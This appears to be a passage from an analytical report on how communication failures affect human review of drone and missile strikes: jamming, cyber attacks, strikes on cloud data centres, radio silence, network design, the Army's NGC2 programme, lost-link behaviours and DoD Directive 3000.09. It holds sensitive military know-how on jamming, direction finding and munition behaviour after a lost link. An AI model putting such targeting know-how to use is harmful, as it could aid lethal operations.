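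*The real cost of Ukraine's Starshield limits* (Cook, 2026) reports that the cap halved the speed of some of Ukraine's most-used drones. A drone flying at 160 km/h takes 75 minutes to reach a target 200 km away, compared with about 38 minutes at twice the speed. The longer flight gives a reviewer more time to change her mind, but unless the drone can send a new picture, the one that justified the launch will be twice as old when the drone arrives. Slower interceptors can also fail to catch their targets. President Volodymyr Zelensky said that Russian drones had got through because interceptors could not fly fast enough, according to *Zelensky says Starshield again being restricted at the front* (Meduza, 2026).

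Responsibility for the limits is disputed. Mint reports that SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, ordered the October limits and that President Donald Trump later asked him to restore the service. Musk denied responsibility, and Trump said he had not given the order. According to Zelensky, SpaceX denied in November that any restrictions were in place and blamed a technical problem. UA.News' *Sybiga poinformował o ograniczeniu prędkości sieci Starlink na Ukrainie* reports that on 2 December Ukraine's foreign minister said the service was still limited, while US Secretary of State Marco Rubio said it worked. Starlink is popular with soldiers partly because it resists jamming, but whoever controls the network can still restrict the service.

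### Cyber attack

In the hours around Russia's invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022, hackers disabled tens of thousands of modems on KA-SAT, a satellite network that the American company Viasat ran and the Ukrainian military used. They broke into the network's management system and sent the modems commands that overwrote part of their memory. The satellite was undamaged, but the modems could no longer connect to it. The attack also cut off remote monitoring of about 5,800 wind turbines in Germany. The United States, Britain and the European Union blamed Russia.

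An attack like this takes long preparation, because hackers must study and enter a network before they can damage it. Watling therefore treats network defence as a wartime job that continues in peacetime. He also points out that keeping links open conflicts with this defence, because a network that accepts data from many kinds of radio and satellite gives an intruder more ways in. He doesn't think anyone can make such a network both useful and impenetrable, and compares it with banking, which survives constant attacks by finding and stopping intrusions.

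An intruder who delays messages by ten minutes may do more harm than one who disables modems, because the delay is harder to notice. The reviewer's map still shows symbols and her approval button still works. Watling wants networks to measure their own latency and alert users when their information is out of date, so that a commander does not discover the delay only when the enemy appears somewhere other than where the map shows.

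### Destroyed data centres and headquarters

A reviewer receives nothing if the computers that produce the recommendations are destroyed, even if every radio still works. On 1 March 2026, the day after the US air campaign against Iran began, Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a nearby explosion damaged a third in Bahrain. The Uptime Institute called this the first confirmed military attack on a cloud provider of AWS's size, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*.

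Fire forced the authorities to cut power to a cluster of Amazon's data centers, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Amazon cloud unit's data centers in UAE, Bahrain damaged in drone strikes*. About 60 services went down, according to 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*. AWS first expected repairs to take at least a day. By 3 March it warned of a "prolonged" recovery, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). Three weeks later, w.media's *AWS Bahrain region experiencing disruption amidst ongoing war* (2026) reported a new disruption in Bahrain amid more drone activity.

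Cloud companies divide a region into availability zones with separate power and cooling, so that a fault in one leaves the others running. The UAE region had three zones, and the strikes knocked out two. If each zone were down 0.1 per cent of the time, independently of the others, two or more would be down together only about three millionths of the time. But failures are not independent when an enemy targets several zones on the same morning.

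The military effect of these strikes is unknown. According to *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE*, the US military uses AWS for the unclassified version of Anthropic's Claude, and possibly for other systems, but has not disclosed whether the strikes affected its operations. The reported damage was to civilian services such as banking and food delivery.

Headquarters are vulnerable for a similar reason. Analysts need computers and electricity, so they tend to gather in one place, where sensors can find them and missiles can reach them. Watling recommends dispersing them, but this makes them depend more on the network, because officers spread across four villages can't talk when the radios fail, as they could in a shared tent. Small drones also threaten communications equipment. The Cipher Brief article mentions a Ukrainian brigade that lost most of its vehicles, drone launch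 sites, antennas and communications equipment to Rubicon, Russia's elite drone unit.

### Radio silence

Sometimes a force cuts its own links, because every transmission can reveal where the sender is. Two direction finders each measure the bearing of a signal, and the transmitter is where the lines cross. An error of two degrees at 20 km shifts a line by about 700 metres, which is accurate enough to send a drone to search the area. Watling explains that on a traditional company radio net, an enemy can pick out the command post from the pattern of messages without understanding a word, and that a specialist who talks to aircraft on a different net is also easy to identify. He expects units to leave the network voluntarily at times to avoid detection, which some may need to do to survive.

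Radio silence is a particular problem for human review because the unit closest to the enemy has to request approval. That unit must also send the evidence, and on a slow link even a small photograph takes about a thousand times longer to send than the request. A rule that requires better evidence can therefore leave the soldiers who send it exposed for longer. A drone team that expects artillery fire after every long transmission has a strong reason to stop requesting approval, or to request it without sending the photograph.

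The reply is much safer, because a headquarters far behind the front can broadcast it and the unit can listen without transmitting. The Japanese fleet that attacked Pearl Harbor sailed on 26 November 1941 under radio silence, and on 2 December it received a coded order from Japan to go ahead. The navy could have recalled the fleet the same way, but the fleet could not have asked a question without risking detection.

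Admiral Karl Dönitz directed German submarines in the Atlantic from shore and needed their radio reports to gather them against convoys. Allied ships and shore stations used those transmissions to locate the submarines, even when a signal lasted less than half a minute. Dönitz's close control was effective against some convoys, but the messages it required helped the Allies sink his submarines.

A silent unit also can't confirm that it has received an order, so headquarters won't know whether anybody heard an abort.

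### The Tornado shot down in 2003

Late on 22 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Army Patriot missile destroyed a British Tornado jet that was returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) reports the official inquiry's findings.

The Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles. As the Tornado began its descent, its flight path matched the system's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and a symbol on the screen showed one coming straight at the crew. The system sent the aircraft an electronic Identification Friend or Foe (IFF) challenge and got no answer. The crew had about one minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence, within their rules of engagement.

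People made the decision, but with very little information. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only by a radio relay through a neighbouring battery. They had no access to the wider picture of friendly aircraft, which the inquiry thought would probably have helped them identify the Tornado. The Cove's *Lessons learned*, an article on an Australian Army website, suggests that a better-informed crew would have been more likely to override the automatic classification.

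The missing links may also have affected the IFF check. The battery had not loaded the codes for the unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used, and the inquiry believed that poor communications might have made the codes harder to obtain. The encrypted mode worked at the battery but apparently not on the Tornado, probably because of a power failure that gave the crew no warning.

The aircraft might have been lost even with a better network. The inquiry listed eight contributory factors, including overly broad criteria for classifying targets as missiles and training that taught crews to trust the system and fire early. Caplin (2004), a junior defence minister, told Parliament that the loss had no single cause. If the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

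### Losing one path or both

The Patriot crew had lost many of the links that brought it evidence, but it still had full control of the weapon. A jammer near a munition can instead leave the reviewer unable to control the munition while pictures still arrive.

| What fails | Example | What the reviewer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence path | The Patriot battery without the wider air picture | Decide, using old or incomplete information |
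| Decision path | A munition close to a jammer, with its video still getting through | Watch the attack without being able to change it |
| Both | A drone that loses its only satellite link | Nothing until a link returns |

Losing only the evidence path is dangerous because the reviewer can still approve an attack without the missing evidence. To avoid this, she has to notice that something is missing and be willing to wait, which is difficult with one minute left and a warning on the screen. She could still send an abort as a precaution, because stopping an attack requires less evidence than starting one.

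The effect of losing the decision path depends on when it happens. If the munition is still waiting for approval and cannot attack without it, the target survives, but if the officer has already approved the strike, she can no longer stop it. In the imagined strike, a receiver jammed at 10:03 would have prevented the attack on the farm, while one jammed at 10:09 would have kept the officer from calling it off, and the two people on the tractor would have died.

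When both paths fail, the officer may not know why. Headquarters stops receiving the picture and gets no reply, whether the drone is jammed, is behind a ridge, is keeping radio silence or has crashed.

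## Networks built to keep the human connected

A second communication link can help a headquarters find out what has happened to a drone when the first link fails. If the satellite link is dead but a short text from the drone still arrives by radio, the drone has not crashed, and the reviewer may still be able to stop its attack. Network designers can't keep every link working in a war, but they can add alternatives and have the surviving links carry the most important messages first.

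### Three networks instead of one

Watling thinks an army shouldn't build a single network for everything it sends, because its users need different things. Soldiers who want to know which of the troops around them are friendly need small, frequent updates from nearby. Officers directing missiles at moving targets need data within seconds, often from sensors beyond the horizon. A general's staff need large files to plan next week's attack, but can wait for them. If one network delivered large files to everyone within seconds, it would quickly drain the batteries of the soldiers relaying them.

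He proposes three networks:

| Network | Job | Acceptable delay | Distance | Main technology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tactical network | Helps neighbouring units follow each other's positions | Medium | Short | Radio mesh |
| "Kill web" | Connects sensors and weapons with a fire-control headquarters | Low | Medium | Any bearer that works |
| "Combat cloud" | Carries orders, plans and reports | High | Long | Satellite links to shared storage |

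Common data standards would let information pass between networks. In one of Watling's examples, a helicopter joins a company's radio mesh and picks up a report of enemy vehicles about to attack. It forwards the report to the fire-control headquarters over Link 16, a data link that NATO aircraft and ships use. The headquarters can then order the helicopter to track the vehicles.

The imagined strike would mainly use the kill web. Planning files and older photographs of the farm would travel through the combat cloud, where they could not delay an abort order.

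Watling did not design these networks around human approval. He writes that keeping a human in the loop is usually not viable because it defeats the purpose of using AI to save time, and he prefers people to supervise from on the loop. Much of the AI he has in mind plans routes, combines sensor data and rations bandwidth, and an officer does not need to approve every routing choice. He accepts that some decisions still need human judgement. A force that promises human approval of each strike has to add that requirement to his design, and the natural place to start is the order in which the network sends messages.

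### Which messages go first

In Watling's design, staff configure the network before an operation to rank messages by how quickly each kind of data loses its value and by which units hold the weapons. The sender's seniority does not affect the ranking, so a sergeant's warning can go ahead of a general's routine question. Urgent data takes any open route, and other data uses the spare capacity.

Watling's reasoning suggests a ranking of the messages that human review needs, although he does not give one himself. The sending times are for a link of 10 kilobits per second.

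| Priority | Message | Size | Sending time | What may happen if it is lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Abort | 200 bytes | 0.16 seconds | People die in an attack that the reviewer tried to stop |
| 2 | Refusal | 200 bytes | 0.16 seconds | Another officer approves the strike without knowing of the refusal |
| 3 | Approval | 200 bytes | 0.16 seconds | The target escapes |
| 4 | One image | 100 kilobytes | 80 seconds | The reviewer has nothing to judge |

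A weapon that needs approval to attack will not attack just because a refusal is lost in transmission. The loss still matters because a deputy or another headquarters may be considering the same request. If the weapon instead attacks unless somebody objects, a refusal is as urgent as an order to abort.

The image ranks last because it is 500 times larger than the other messages, even though the reviewer needs it before she can properly approve anything. The ranking only determines which waiting message goes next, so an abort could still wait 80 seconds for an image that is already being sent. The radio should therefore split the image into small packets. With one-kilobyte packets, an abort waits less than a second.

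A low-priority message may also never arrive. Suppose 500 soldiers' devices share this link and each sends a 100-byte position report every 30 seconds. The reports need more than 13 kilobits per second, but the link carries only 10. If the reports take priority over images, approvals will still get through but images will not. Reserving a fifth of the link for images would deliver one in just under seven minutes, which is slow but still allows some review of targets that stay put.

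### Several bearers

The most common protection is to give a unit several bearers and a router that switches between them. Armies traditionally write a PACE plan, which lists primary, alternate, contingency and emergency means of communication. Watling objects that an enemy can predict this sequence and prepare for it. He prefers equipment that sends data over whatever combination of bearers is working.

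Suppose a unit has a satellite terminal, a mesh radio and a private 5G link. Each works 70 per cent of the time, and they fail independently. At least one link then works 97.3 per cent of the time, but all three are down together for the other 2.7 per cent (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3), or about 39 minutes a day.

The gain disappears if the same cause disables all three. They may draw power from one generator, pass through one router or check passwords on one server. The next table keeps each bearer at 70 per cent and varies how much of its 30 per cent downtime comes from a shared cause:

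| Downtime from a shared cause | Time with at least one bearer |
|---|---|
| None | 97.3% |
| 10% of the time | 89.0% |
| 20% of the time | 79.8% |
| 30% of the time | 70.0% |

In the last row, three bearers are no better than one, so a unit in this position would gain more from a second generator than from a fourth radio.

Each link added in a row makes a connection less reliable, because every link must work. An image might go from a drone to a relay, a ground station, a regional network, headquarters and finally the reviewer's screen. If each of the five links works 95 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the whole chain works 0.95⁵, or 77 per cent, of the time. If a late abort has to return over five more links, the round trip works 60 per cent of the time. Duplicating one link in the first chain raises its reliability only to 81 per cent, while duplicating all five raises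 it to nearly 99 per cent.

Switching links also takes time. A satellite link that needs a few minutes to reconnect is useless as a backup for an abort with a 90-second deadline. The officer's equipment can avoid the switch by sending an abort over every link at once, but the munition then needs several receivers, and the extra transmissions make the sender easier to find.

### Getting a signal past hills and jammers

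In a radio mesh, or mobile ad hoc network, every device also relays messages for the others. A message can therefore go around a hill by passing from one soldier to the next, and no single transmission stands out as coming from the command post. On a single shared channel, though, a photograph that makes three hops occupies the channel three times. Watling warns that routing becomes less reliable as a mesh grows, so he would use meshes for companies and not to connect a whole army. Because an enemy could capture a radio, Watling suggests that members of the mesh should be able to eject a device and have to approve any new one.

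A relay aircraft flies high enough to send signals farther before the curve of the Earth blocks them. An antenna on a 10-metre mast can reach a munition flying at 20 metres from up to about 31 kilometres away. Putting the antenna on a drone at 100 metres would extend that to about 60 kilometres, and on an aircraft at 3,000 metres to about 240. The US Army already issues antennas that hang from tethered drones, according to GAO. But many units may depend on one relay, and an enemy can find it because it has to transmit. Shooting it down cuts off all of those units.

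A large constellation of low-orbit satellites can lose several without much effect. A terminal on the ground points a narrow beam at the sky, so a jammer on the ground has to get its noise in from the side. But few countries own such a constellation, and Ukraine has learned how much an army can lose when the owner limits the service or the software fails. A second constellation protects against this only if it has a different owner and different software.

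Directional antennas help because they are more sensitive in some directions than others. In the jamming example above, noise at the munition was 100 times stronger than the controller's signal. An antenna 100 times more sensitive towards the controller than towards the jammer would make the two equally strong at the receiver. On a 10 MHz channel, this would raise the limit from about 0.14 to 10 megabits per second. The munition must keep the antenna pointed correctly as it turns, and the antenna does not help if the jammer and the controller lie in the same direction.

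A radio can also spread a slow message across a wide channel, so that the signal is weaker than the noise at any one frequency. A receiver that knows the spreading pattern can recover the message, while an enemy without it may not notice the transmission. Spreading 10 kilobits per second over 10 MHz gives the signal an advantage of roughly 1,000 over noise. Because the method sacrifices speed, it works well for an abort command but badly for a photograph.

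Lasers can carry much more data in a beam that is very hard to detect or jam. Watling suggests aiming them at a relay drone flying behind the brigade. Fog, smoke or a ridge can block the beam.

### Fibre-optic drones

A fibre-optic drone unwinds a thin glass fibre behind it, which carries video to the pilot and commands to the drone as pulses of light. Radio noise does not affect the fibre, and the drone emits no radio signal for an enemy to locate. Russian forces began using such drones widely in 2024, and Ukrainian forces followed.

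The main advantage for human review is a picture that stays clear in the last seconds before impact, when a radio link is usually at its worst. A person who sees a tractor pull up can still steer away.

The spool is the main drawback. Ten kilometres of fibre weigh a kilogram or more, which leaves less capacity for explosives and batteries. The fibre can snag on trees or break when the drone turns sharply, and the strand it leaves on the ground may lead enemy troops to the pilot. The drone cannot fly further than its fibre, so it cannot replace a long-range weapon.

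The fibre-optic cable connects the drone only to its pilot. If the officer who must approve the strike is at brigade headquarters, the video has to travel there by another link, which an enemy may be able to jam. Ukrainian teams that include a commander can avoid this problem if that commander has the authority to approve the strike.

### Messages that wait and computers that travel

Some messages do not need a continuous connection. With *store-and-forward* messaging, a computer keeps a message until a link opens and then sends it on. In Watling's example of a combat cloud that works this way, four supply trucks connect briefly by satellite, download an order and disconnect before they move. Their report waits in the local mesh until there is capacity to upload it. The sender and recipient do not have to be online at the same time, so an enemy has to jam for much longer to block the message.

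The method suits orders, reference photographs and updates to the no-strike list. It is dangerous for approvals, which may be out of date when they arrive, so each needs an expiry time. The munition must also act on the most recently sent message, not the most recently received, because a delayed approval could arrive after a later refusal. An abort command may also arrive too late if it has to wait for a link.

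Edge computing reduces the need for distant links by putting the software near the people who use it. A computer in a vehicle can run the detection model and keep copies of maps, older images and the no-strike list, so the reviewer beside it can continue working after a strike on a cloud data centre. Edge computing helps even aircraft with excellent radios. Watling notes that an F-35 fighter generates far more data than it can transmit, so it has to select what is urgent and unload the rest after landing.

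Local copies get out of date, however. If a school is added to the no-strike list on Monday and a cut-off brigade last received an update on Sunday, the brigade's computer will not show the restriction. Each copy should display its date, and the software could require a more senior officer's approval once the list is older than, say, two days. Edge computers also need power in the field, and an enemy may capture them.

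Edge computing also poses a risk because it keeps generating recommendations when the reviewer cannot be reached. A drone with its own detection software can find ten targets while its link is down. This helps human review only if the system holds those targets until a person can assess them.

### Moving the reviewer closer

A force can also shorten the chain by putting the reviewer near the weapon. If each link works 95 per cent of the time, an evidence path with two links works 90 per cent of the time, compared with 77 per cent for one with five. The shorter path also relies on fewer companies, routers and satellites that might fail.

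Watling opposes making this the normal arrangement for fire missions. A small unit has fewer sensors to compare, so it is more likely to mistake something beyond its sight for a target. It may also use a scarce missile on the threat in front of it without knowing that a greater one is approaching elsewhere. The higher headquarters loses information too. He makes an exception for guns that support a particular battalion. Headquarters could clear that battalion's requests automatically and send them straight to the guns.

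That exception is reasonable when the battalion can see the target, but someone in the battalion then has to make the judgement. An officer under fire may see the target better than one at headquarters but have less time to examine it.

Watling describes a middle course, a fire-control headquarters that would fit in ten shipping-container units with seven support vehicles and that staff could hide in a supermarket depot or underground. Fibre-optic cables would connect it to transmitters some distance away, so an enemy who traced the signal would find an antenna instead of the reviewers. The staff would still have several kinds of intelligence to compare. Such a headquarters is easier to protect than a large one, but keeping its staff small would require the AI that Watling proposes.

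### CJADC2 and the problem of separate systems

Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control (CJADC2) is the Pentagon's effort, begun in 2019, to let its services and allies share data. It is a concept rather than a single system. GAO's *Defense Command and Control* (2025) found that the Pentagon had no framework to guide spending on it or measure progress, and that the services were working largely in isolation. GAO made three recommendations and still listed all of them as open in July 2026.

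The early slogan for CJADC2 was "every sensor-to-every shooter". A senior Air Force official called this goal unrealistic and unhelpful, according to GAO's *Defense Command and Control*. Officials at several of the 11 combatant commands, which run US operations, could not explain how their own projects contributed to CJADC2. Excessive secrecy also stops data from moving, and a reviewer who lacks clearance for an image will not see it even over a good link. Analysts also retype data from one system into another, which takes time and can introduce errors.

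Better connections would also give reviewers more to do. The Army's XVIII Airborne Corps processed 55 targets a day in one operation, and its officials told GAO that advanced AI might raise this to 5,000. If each review took ten minutes, 5,000 a day would require about 35 reviewers on duty around the clock.

CSIS criticises the fragmentation more sharply. The Pentagon made Maven the core of CJADC2, but the Navy, Air Force and Army are each building their own software alongside it, and drone manufacturers add programs for their own drones. In May 2026 the Army held an event at Fort Carson where companies tried to make their systems exchange data. CSIS calls the event a step in the right direction but only a patch.

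CSIS wants one shared software layer and Watling wants three networks. The two proposals are compatible because a force can send data in one format over many different bearers. The worst combination is incompatible programs that all depend on the same satellite service. A single software layer can also become a shared cause of failure, so its local copies should keep working when the central one stops.

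CSIS also calls a drone's dependence on the link to its operator a critical weakness, and it wants the military to experiment with more autonomy. The software that brings video to a reviewer could later direct the drone without her, so funding better networks does not necessarily protect human review.

Britain and NATO are trying to connect their forces as well. In 2025 the British government promised more than £1 billion for a "digital targeting web" that would link sensors and weapons by 2027. Morpheus, an earlier effort to replace the British Army's radios, went badly, and in 2023 the Ministry of Defence ended General Dynamics' contract for a central part of it. NATO bought a version of Maven in 2025 for its operational headquarters.

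### The US Army's new network

Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), the system whose early prototype drew the critical security memo, is the Army's attempt to put all its command data on one platform. It has four layers: applications, data, computers and the links that carry the data. The links include satellites, mesh radios and high-frequency radios. They accounted for $1.7 billion of the $3.3 billion the Army requested for fiscal year 2026, according to GAO.

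Anduril led the prototype for the 4th Infantry Division, and Lockheed Martin led the one for the 25th. In June 2026 the Army put Anduril in charge of a common data layer, with Palantir as a partner, according to the Army's *Army and industry align on common data baseline* (2026). On 30 September it gave Anduril a contract initially worth $162.8 million, and up to $1.8 billion over five years, according to Military Times' *Anduril awarded contract to expand US Army’s next-gen battlefield command system* (2026).

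The Army hopes to equip 11 divisions and four corps with NGC2 by the end of fiscal year 2032. GAO found that the Army had no schedule for when each unit would receive it and no estimate of the total cost. Equipping the 4th Infantry Division alone costs over $1 billion, so equipping 11 similar divisions would cost more than $11 billion. III Armored Corps, in Texas, is already receiving a basic version (Lawrence, 2026, *III Armored Corps receiving baseline NGC2 capabilities*). I Corps, which covers the Indo-Pacific, is due to have the system by the end of fiscal year 2027, but its commander said in October that this depended on funding (Ceder, 2026, *Timing to roll out US Army’s NGC2 depends on funds, commander says*). An Anduril executive said there is no "locked plan" for later divisions (Defense Daily, *NGC2 Architecture To Be Deployed Across Army’s I Corps*).

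### What happened under jamming

The hardest published test of NGC2's links was Ivy Mass, a 4th Infantry Division exercise in Colorado in spring 2026. The opposing force had a dozen high-powered jammers and 11 teams of hackers, according to Breaking Defense's *Inside the Army’s efforts to jam its own forces* (2026). The division's commander, Major General Patrick Ellis, said it was by far the largest use of jamming and hacking in one place in his 31-year career.

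The opposing force did best when it jammed the network only partly. Soldiers who lost their links completely recognised an attack and switched on equipment to find the jammer. Those with slow or unreliable links often assumed that something was broken and spent their time troubleshooting. Under partial jamming, a reviewer might likewise receive a text recommendation promptly but blame a slow computer when the photograph never finishes loading. Breaking Defense reports that developers are still working on algorithms for NGC2 that would tell users whether a fault or a jammer is responsible.

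The opposing force benefited from dispersion. It moved the units that transmitted most as far as possible from the division's sensors, and its command posts could still communicate with units further back. Ellis said NGC2 likewise let his division spread out and command "from anywhere", though this makes the division more dependent on the network.

Engineers simulated some of the jamming without radio, to avoid disrupting civilian networks. They fitted small devices into the cables of the division's vehicles to imitate the loss of low-orbit satellite and mobile-phone links. Feeney (2026), in *Emulating the invisible threat*, an official Army article, explains that soldiers then had to work out the cause and move to their backup systems. The outages were real for the soldiers, so the method fairly tested their reactions and automatic switching, but not how well a satellite antenna resists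 a jammer.

Feeney also writes that soldiers sent hundreds of reports of overcoming interference, compared with two or three in a typical exercise. The increase shows that they had much more practice, but not how often they succeeded, because more jamming creates more chances to overcome it. Neither published account gives the share of messages that got through or the time units took to restore a link.

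After a larger exercise in California in July, the Army declared NGC2 ready for use by more units. U.S. Army's *Army leaders* (2026) quotes Ellis describing it as "functional but not optimized." The announcement describes the system's communications as resilient but gives no results for how they performed under jamming.

Few of the companies' claims address whether these networks keep the human connected. Anduril says that a common data layer lets the Army add sensors and applications without rebuilding the system, which would be useful but is not evidence that a message survives jamming. Military Times reports that the May exercise involved more than 160 edge computers and 2,500 devices, but those figures measure the network's size, not how many devices stayed connected.

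Ellis told Breaking Defense, "We're not going to tech our way out of this problem." Some of his remedies were old, such as having soldiers move to different terrain or higher ground when they sense interference.

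## What a weapon does when the link is lost

A *lost link* is the state in which a remotely supervised system no longer receives messages from its operator. A munition that loses its link keeps flying, but nobody can tell it what to do, so its designers or operators have to decide its response before launch. Many cheap drones have no useful response. According to CSIS, most of today's unmanned systems fall out of the sky or drift off course when jamming, terrain or distance cuts the connection.

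A better-equipped munition first has to detect the loss. Its controller can send a short message every second, even when there are no new orders, and the munition's software treats the link as lost if too many seconds pass without one. A two-second limit would be exceeded whenever a row of trees briefly blocked the signal, but with a 20-second limit, a munition flying at 50 metres per second covers a kilometre before it reacts. The messages need signatures, as approvals do, because an enemy who could imitate them could block a real abort order while the link still appeared to work.

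### Five default behaviours

The possible responses are listed here from the least freedom for the weapon to the most.

| Behaviour | Human decision that still stands | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Self-disable | None, because the attack is over | The munition falls on people, or the enemy recovers it |
| Return | The order to come back, given before launch | It cannot find its way, or it leads the enemy to its crew |
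| Wait | Any approval already given, until it expires | The battery runs out or air defences shoot it down |
| Continue to the selected target | The approval of that target | The target has moved or civilians have arrived, and nobody can abort |
| Search for a new target | The choice of area and of target types | It attacks something that no person has looked at |

A munition that disables itself to end an attack can still be dangerous. If it cuts its motor over a town, its warhead falls there, so it should make the fuse safe first and, if it can, come down on empty ground.

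Flying home suits an expensive aircraft better than a loitering munition, which may have no way to land and too little battery for the return flight. An enemy who jams the radio link may also be jamming satellite navigation, and a drone with no other way to find its position cannot find its way back.

If the weapon waits and the link comes back, the reviewer can still make the decision. Circling next to the jammer will probably not restore the link. In the earlier example of a jammer at the target, a munition 15 kilometres from its controller could receive almost 40 times as much data as one 19 kilometres away. A sensible waiting routine therefore sends the weapon back to where the link last worked.

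Only the last two behaviours let an attack go ahead, and choosing between them and the first three is hard because jamming is deliberate. Suppose that in the imagined strike a jammer blocked the munition's receiver at 10:09, just as the tractor stopped beside the launcher. A munition set to break off after five seconds without a message would have turned away at 10:09:05, and the two people on the tractor would have lived. But it would also have turned away if there had been no tractor. An enemy could then protect every launcher with a cheap jammer, which would defeat most attacks on defended targets because jamming is strongest near the jammer, so a force that expects heavy jamming will want its munitions to continue.

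The default behaviour when the link is lost can vary by strike. Software can make a munition wait if it has no approval yet, continue to an approved launcher in open desert, and break off if the target is near a town. It can also combine behaviours, so that a munition waits five minutes, then returns, and disables itself if the battery will not last. The reviewer's screen should show the commander's chosen default before she approves the strike. If she expects to be able to abort but the munition will continue after the link is lost, she may accept a risk to a nearby farm that she would otherwise have refused.

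### How an approval gets older

A reviewer approves an attack based on conditions at a particular place and time. While the link works, the reviewer can use new images to correct that approval. After the link is lost, conditions can still change, but the reviewer can no longer update the approval.

For a moving target, the uncertainty is easy to calculate. A vehicle with speed *v* can be anywhere within a distance *vt* after time *t*, which is a circle with an area of

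A = π(vt)²

The area grows with the square of the time, so doubling the delay makes it four times as large. For a vehicle at 40 km/h:

| Time since the last image | Greatest distance | Possible area |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 0.67 km | 1.4 km² |
| 5 minutes | 3.3 km | 35 km² |
| 10 minutes | 6.7 km | 140 km² |
| 30 minutes | 20 km | 1,257 km² |

Roads, rivers and hills reduce these areas, and the vehicle may not have moved at all. But suppose the vehicle could be anywhere in the circle, and a munition flies to its last known position with a camera that covers 500 metres in every direction. The camera would cover more than half of the circle if the munition arrived after one minute, and about 2 per cent if it arrived after five.

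The camera may also see the wrong vehicle. If there is one similar truck for every 5 km², the five-minute circle contains about seven. Software that attacks the first truck it finds is then choosing a target, even if its designers say it is continuing to the one the officer approved. Her choice stays meaningful only if the munition recognises that particular truck or aborts the attack.

A fixed target stays where it was, but people come and go. Suppose the site is empty when the officer approves the strike and that groups of people arrive at random, on average one every 30 minutes. The chance that at least one group has arrived after *t* minutes is

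P = 1 − e^(−t/30)

The chance that at least one car has arrived is 28 per cent after ten minutes, 63 per cent after half an hour and 86 per cent after an hour, though some cars may have left again. At a busy petrol station, where a car might arrive every two minutes, the chance is over 99 per cent after ten minutes.

A force can use these calculations to set expiry times. If it will accept no more than a 10 per cent chance that people have arrived at the first site, the approval should expire after about three minutes, which is shorter than the munition's flight in the imagined strike. For most fixed targets, the officer therefore needs either a late image or a strong reason to believe the site will stay empty.

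### Last-stage guidance in Ukraine

Handing control to software as late as possible shortens the time between a person's approval and the strike. A pilot flies the drone by video and marks a target on the screen. The software stores what that patch of the image looks like, finds it again in each new frame and steers the drone to keep it in the centre. If jamming cuts the link, the drone continues to the object the pilot marked.

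El País' *Un dron ruso completamente guiado por IA mató a tres civiles ucranianos*, a Spanish version of a New York Times investigation, describes both armies using AI for the "last mile", after a remote pilot has selected the target. Some of Ukraine's newer interceptor drones divide the work similarly. According to Outlook India, the defence ministry said in June 2026 that an operator picks the incoming drone and gives the order to engage, and the interceptor carries out the rest of the interception.

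When a drone takes over its own guidance 500 metres from the target, little time passes between the approval and the impact. At 25 metres per second, the drone arrives 20 seconds later. A truck moving at 40 km/h travels about 220 metres in that time, but the software follows it. A pedestrian can walk about 28 metres, which is enough to enter the blast area unseen by the pilot, though far less can change than during a half-hour flight.

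Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, estimated in 2025 that software that can steer a drone to its target without a stable link raised the hit rate from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. At 15 per cent, a unit uses about seven drones for each hit, while at 75 per cent it needs one or two. These are rough estimates, not results from a published trial, and would vary with the weather, the jamming and the skill of the pilot who would otherwise fly the last stretch.

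A hit also means only that the drone struck the object someone had marked. If pilots mark the wrong object 5 per cent of the time, 100 drones would strike fewer than one wrong object on average at a 15 per cent hit rate, and nearly four at 75 per cent. A commander might launch fewer drones once they are more accurate, but each marking mistake would be more likely to kill someone.

Tracking can go wrong too. When two similar trucks pass each other, the software may switch from one to the other, and smoke can hide the target. Designers therefore still have to decide whether a drone that has lost both its pilot and its target should break off or look for another target.

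El País mentions an argument for putting AI in weapons because it would let them make a decision before impact, which a shell or an unguided bomb cannot do. Designers could apply this idea narrowly, with software that checks the scene after the link fails and can cancel an approved attack but never start one. If it detected people beside the launcher, the munition would turn away. The software would fail to detect some people and mistake some bushes for people, and an enemy could place mannequins around a launcher to make the munition turn away. However, these errors would not change the target the reviewer chose.

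### The lost-communications clause

The first version of the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012, covered semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms, such as a missile on a drone. Designers had to ensure that, if communications degraded or failed, the system did not "autonomously select and engage" targets that an authorised person had not already selected.

The rule allowed all of the five behaviours except the last. A drone could still fly on to a target its operator had chosen, however old the choice was. Meeting the rule was a condition for using the ordinary approval process. A weapon that did not meet it could still be approved, but three of the Pentagon's most senior officials had to approve it before development and again before fielding.

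The 2023 version drops the sentence without giving a reason. It does require weapons to complete engagements within limits of time and area that fit the commander's intentions. A weapon that cannot do so must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input", and without a link it can only terminate the engagement.

The 2012 version already contained a similar time requirement alongside the deleted clause, so this rule is not simply a replacement. The 2023 version added the geographic limit. The two rules also have different triggers. Suppose a commander allows a drone 30 minutes in a given valley and it loses its link after five. The deleted clause would have applied at once, whereas the rule on time and area may not apply for another 25 minutes, as long as the drone stays in the valley.

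Most of the old clause's effect survives in the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon, which "is intended to only engage" targets that an operator has selected. A drone with a mode in which it hunts for new targets after losing its link is an autonomous weapon in that mode. The Department of Defense now explicitly requires senior review of weapons with both semi-autonomous and autonomous modes, unless an exception for defensive or non-lethal uses applies. In this respect the new text is broader than the old clause, because it covers weapons with such modes on any platform, not only unmanned ones. The drafters may have considered the old clause redundant.

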